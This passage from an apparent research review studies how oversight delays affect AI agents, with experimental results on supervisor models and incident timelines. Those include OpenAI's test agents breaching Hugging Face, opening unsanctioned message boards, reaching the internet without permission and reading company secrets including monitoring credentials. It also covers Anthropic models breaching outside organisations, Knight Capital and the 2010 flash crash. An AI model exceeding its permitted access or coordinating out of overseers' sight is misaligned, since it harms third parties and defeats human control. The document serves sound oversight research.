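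The test used 62 runs that reliably failed and 25 that reliably succeeded. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate on the failing runs by 45.5 percentage points and intervened in two of the 25 successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate the least, by 30.6 points. But its corrections raised the rate by 45.2 points when it saw the complete record of the same failed runs and knew that they had failed. A model's good analysis after an incident is therefore weak evidence that it could have prevented the incident.

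The researchers also forced GPT-6.1 Sol to place its correction at the final step of each failed run, which reduced the gain from 45.2 points to 28.1. Of the available results, this comes closest to measuring the effect of late correction, although the experiment varied the position of the correction, not the overseer's reaction time.

Acting early has a drawback when the supervisor can act only once. GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions came about 31% of the way through the run on average, the earliest of the five supervisors. Most of these interventions made the agent read something it had missed instead of correcting the action, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The agents in this experiment did not edit themselves, so a correction that suited an agent at one step was not outdated by the next.

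### The experiment that is missing

Searches of the preprint literature have found no experiment that varies the overseer's delay for a self-editing agent and counts the irreversible outcomes. This is the main gap in the evidence, because such an experiment would test the models' shared assumption.

Two studies come close to testing how delayed oversight affects irreversible harm. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) varies when a reviewer checks an agent and returns it to an earlier state. Reviews at adaptively chosen times worked better than more frequent reviews on a fixed schedule, but the study measured task completion, not harm. *DeepFact* (2026) varies how many disputed answers in a changing benchmark auditors check. After one round, the benchmark was 80.4% accurate when auditors checked every dispute and 73.4% accurate when they checked three quarters. By the third round,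 the gap had shrunk to 1.4 points. Partial auditing could catch up because an error missed in one round could still be corrected in the next.

Researchers could test the effect of delay by giving the same agent the same task and delaying its review by 0, 1, 5 or 20 edits. With a delay of zero, the reviewer would see each edit before it took effect. With the other delays, the agent would keep working and editing itself while it waited for review. The task should run in a simulation and include actions, such as payments, that can't be undone during a run. The researchers could still rewind the simulation between runs. They could also let an agent run until it makes a harmful edit, copy its whole state and continue each copy with a different delay. The copies would then differ only in when they were reviewed and in random variation.

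The main result would be the share of runs that end in an unrecoverable outcome. The theories discussed earlier predict different patterns, shown here with invented numbers for runs with one harmful edit.

| What causes the loss | 0 edits | 1 edit | 5 edits | 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2% chance of loss during each edit's delay | 0% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Damage that becomes irreversible after 10 edits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
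| Sudden losses unrelated to the harmful edit | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The researchers should also revert the harmful edit at the end of each run and measure how much of the changed behaviour remains. If Tallam is right, a larger share should remain after longer delays. They would need to compare the reverted agent with one that gathered its own memories without the harmful edit. To measure how much of the loss comes from delay alone, they could also insert the harmful instruction into agents that cannot edit themselves.

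Such an experiment would need about 435 independent runs for each delay to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% loss rate from a 10% one at the usual significance level. Researchers could avoid many runs in which nothing goes wrong by inserting the harmful edit themselves, but they would then need separate data on how often agents make such edits on their own.

Experiments should use the same reviewer at every delay, because people and programs miss different things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects. Even an immediate review will therefore let some harmful edits through. An automated reviewer could keep up with the agent. In tests of *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a model that checks an agent's actions, each check took 1.57 seconds, while the agent took 3.75 seconds per step.

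Counting the delay in edits makes agents of different speeds comparable, but an operator needs to know it in hours, so the researchers should also record how long each edit and each loss takes. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes comparing the shortest observed time to harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent, under a realistic workload with several agents running at once. The shortest time is the right one to use when a loss is irreversible, because an overseer who is only fast enough for the average case would be too late in many others.

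## How long detection took in recorded incidents

Reports on real incidents can't replace the missing experiment, but they show how long some overseers took to detect or stop a problem. In the best-documented AI case of 2026, the companies took days to notice or understand what the agents were doing. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, staff saw the problem as soon as the market opened and then needed 45 minutes to stop it.

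| Incident | Start of the event | Detection | Effective response | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test environment, 2026 | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June | 5 July | Partly: OpenAI rebuilt the service, but agents soon reached the internet again |
| Hugging Face intrusion, as the victim saw it | 11 July, 04:38 | Probably 13 July | 13 July | Partly: new credentials, but no way to recall copied code |
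| The same intrusion, as OpenAI saw it | 11 July, 04:38 | 20 July | None in time; Hugging Face had already ended it | As above |
| OpenAI's internal systems, 2026 | 19 July, before 12:03 | 19 July, 12:03 | From 17:37 | Partly: a rebuild, after agents had read 956 secrets |
| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | 18 June | August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2026 | April | By 30 July | Unclear | Unclear |
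| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 9:30 (first warning 8:01) | 9:30 | About 45 minutes later | No: a loss of over $460 million |
| US markets, 6 May 2010 | 14:32 | 14:45:28, automatic | 14:45:33 | Partly: prices recovered |

*Times are UTC for the AI cases and US Eastern for the trading cases.*

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives the times of the main events to the minute in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

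Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to a shared service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the hacking tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity had made it unavailable. The observation delay was about a day, and the action delay was another eight days. Part of those eight days was also a failure to observe, because the people in charge of incident response had not yet understood how significant the agents' messages were.

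The correction lasted less than two days. OpenAI had the rebuilt service running by 01:16 on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

That evening, agents set up a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the agents' records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that more than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours, and that about 700 were taking part in the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. If "a few hours" means five at most, the number of agents on the board at first doubled at least every 53 minutes. This is the closest figure to a measured drift rate in any of these incidents. But it measures how fast agents found the board, not how fast each one changed, and later increases came partly from OpenAI launching more agents.

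The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. Within 26 minutes, they had posted Hugging Face credentials on the message board. They downloaded private source code at 00:50 on 13 July, 44 hours after the first breach. Hugging Face cut their access later that day. The last recorded action was at 14:14, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's reconstruction. Hugging Face therefore took up to 58 hours to react, which was too late to protect the code.

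Most of the 58 hours seems to have been observation delay. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July at the earliest, at least 40 hours passed before detection. Security tools produced signals during the attack, but as noze explains, the company's systems did not connect them or rank them as urgent. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

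The agents took 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds, so even a responder who needed only an hour would have been about 320 actions late. Luck may also have limited the attack, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

The length of the delay depends on when the count starts. noze puts the intrusion at four and a half days, counting from the agents' first recovered action on 9 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, separates this earlier activity from the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. The later date is fairer for judging Hugging Face, because the agents were not in its production systems before then.

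OpenAI, which was responsible for overseeing the agents, took longer to detect the attack. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about activity inside OpenAI led its staff back to the hacking tests. On 20 July, they found evidence that OpenAI's own agents had probably carried out the attack. The observation delay was nine days, and Hugging Face had ended the attack a week before OpenAI found this evidence.

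The action delay after that alert also allowed harm. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By 14:43, agents were reading 956 of the company's stored secrets, so only a response within 2 hours and 40 minutes could have prevented this. OpenAI spent some of the five and a half hours working out what the alert meant, and that time could equally count as observation delay. A slow response can also put the overseer's own monitoring tools at risk. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

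The response continued after the tests stopped. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the affected family of models were shut down by 23 July, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

The limit on a one-off stop depends on harm time, which here varies greatly with which event counts as the first sign. For the stolen source code, harm time was 48 days from the messages seen in May, just over two weeks from the June alert, and 44 hours from the first breach. An overseer with a 14-day delay would have been in time if someone had acted on the May messages, but far too late if the response had begun at the breach.

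Delay may also have changed the agents. While earlier agents had an unintended message board and internet access, OpenAI trained the agents that set up the new board. If the model learned to look for such channels then, taking the service offline in July would not have removed what it learned from its weights. That would be a real example of Tallam's concern that a late correction leaves deeper layers unchanged. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the model learned this behaviour then.

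### Two cases with fewer dates

The reported dates for the Australian Medicare portal suggest a longer observation delay. An AI agent accessed the portal on 18 June 2026 and OpenAI knew of the access in August, so OpenAI's observation delay was between 44 and 74 days. The Australian government learned of the access on 10 September, so its observation delay was 84 days if it had no warning of its own. The time OpenAI took to inform the government was an action delay for OpenAI and part of the government's observation delay.

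On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest breach came three to four months before the disclosure. This interval is an upper limit on the observation delay, because Anthropic may have discovered the breaches well before it announced them. At Hugging Face, the disclosure came three days after the company cut the agents' access, but the gap may be different elsewhere.

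### Automated trading

Regulators have reconstructed some trading failures in enough detail to separate the two delays. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes one such failure. On 1 August 2012, Knight's order-routing software began using old, faulty code on one of its eight servers. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades.

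Knight could have noticed the error before any of these trades took place. Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the error. The messages were not designed as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. This was an observation delay even though staff already had the information.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building in an account. The remaining 45 minutes were therefore mostly action delay, although staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring tool also lagged under the volume of trades and produced inaccurate reports. Knight had no procedure telling employees when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

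In one attempted repair, staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then began using the faulty old code as well. Restoring an earlier version is safe only if that version does not contain the fault.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of unwanted sales. If these positions had grown evenly, they would have increased by about $2.5 million per second and passed the account's $2 million limit before any person could have reacted. Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic stop. Under the same assumption, a person who stopped the trading after five minutes would still have kept the positions to about a ninth of their final size. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

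Intervention came much faster in the crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., a large seller's program began selling E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:42 p.m., the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9%. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, told the Senate that it fell another 573 points in the next five minutes.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, according to the official report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Joint slides from the regulators that May (SEC and CFTC, 2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. The pause came about 13 and a half minutes after the selling program started, but no human decision delayed it once the market met the exchange's condition for a pause.

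CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. Other traders were willing to buy, and the pause gave them time to do so.

The five-second pause had a limited reach. The official CFTC and SEC report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, treats the loss of liquidity in individual stocks separately from the loss in E-Mini futures. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee say that the pause worked well that day but could be too short if major news moved the market. With only one such event, it's hard to tell whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

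### How the sample is skewed

Oversight fails more often in these cases than in incidents overall, because companies rarely publish incidents they caught in time. Suppose overseers stop 90 of 100 incidents before any serious harm, and the public hears of all 10 failures but only 9 of the successes. The failure rate in the public record would then be 53%, although the true rate is 10%.

Observation delays may have the opposite bias, because the table cannot include incidents that nobody has discovered yet. It therefore leaves out some of the longest delays, especially among recent cases.

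Companies also supplied many of these times themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues confirm that their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the times of its 19 July alert and its response.

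Most of the agents were also not changing themselves in the sense that matters for the models. Engineers had changed Knight's software, and the seller's program in 2010 followed people's instructions. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and changed what the group could do, but the reports don't describe them editing their own weights or instructions during the attack. The incidents can supply plausible values for the reaction delay, but not for the drift rate of an agent that rewrites itself.

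The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. To measure delay, the logs would need to record, for each incident, when the first sign appeared, when the first alert came, when the decision to act was made and when the action took effect. They would also need to include incidents that overseers stopped in time.
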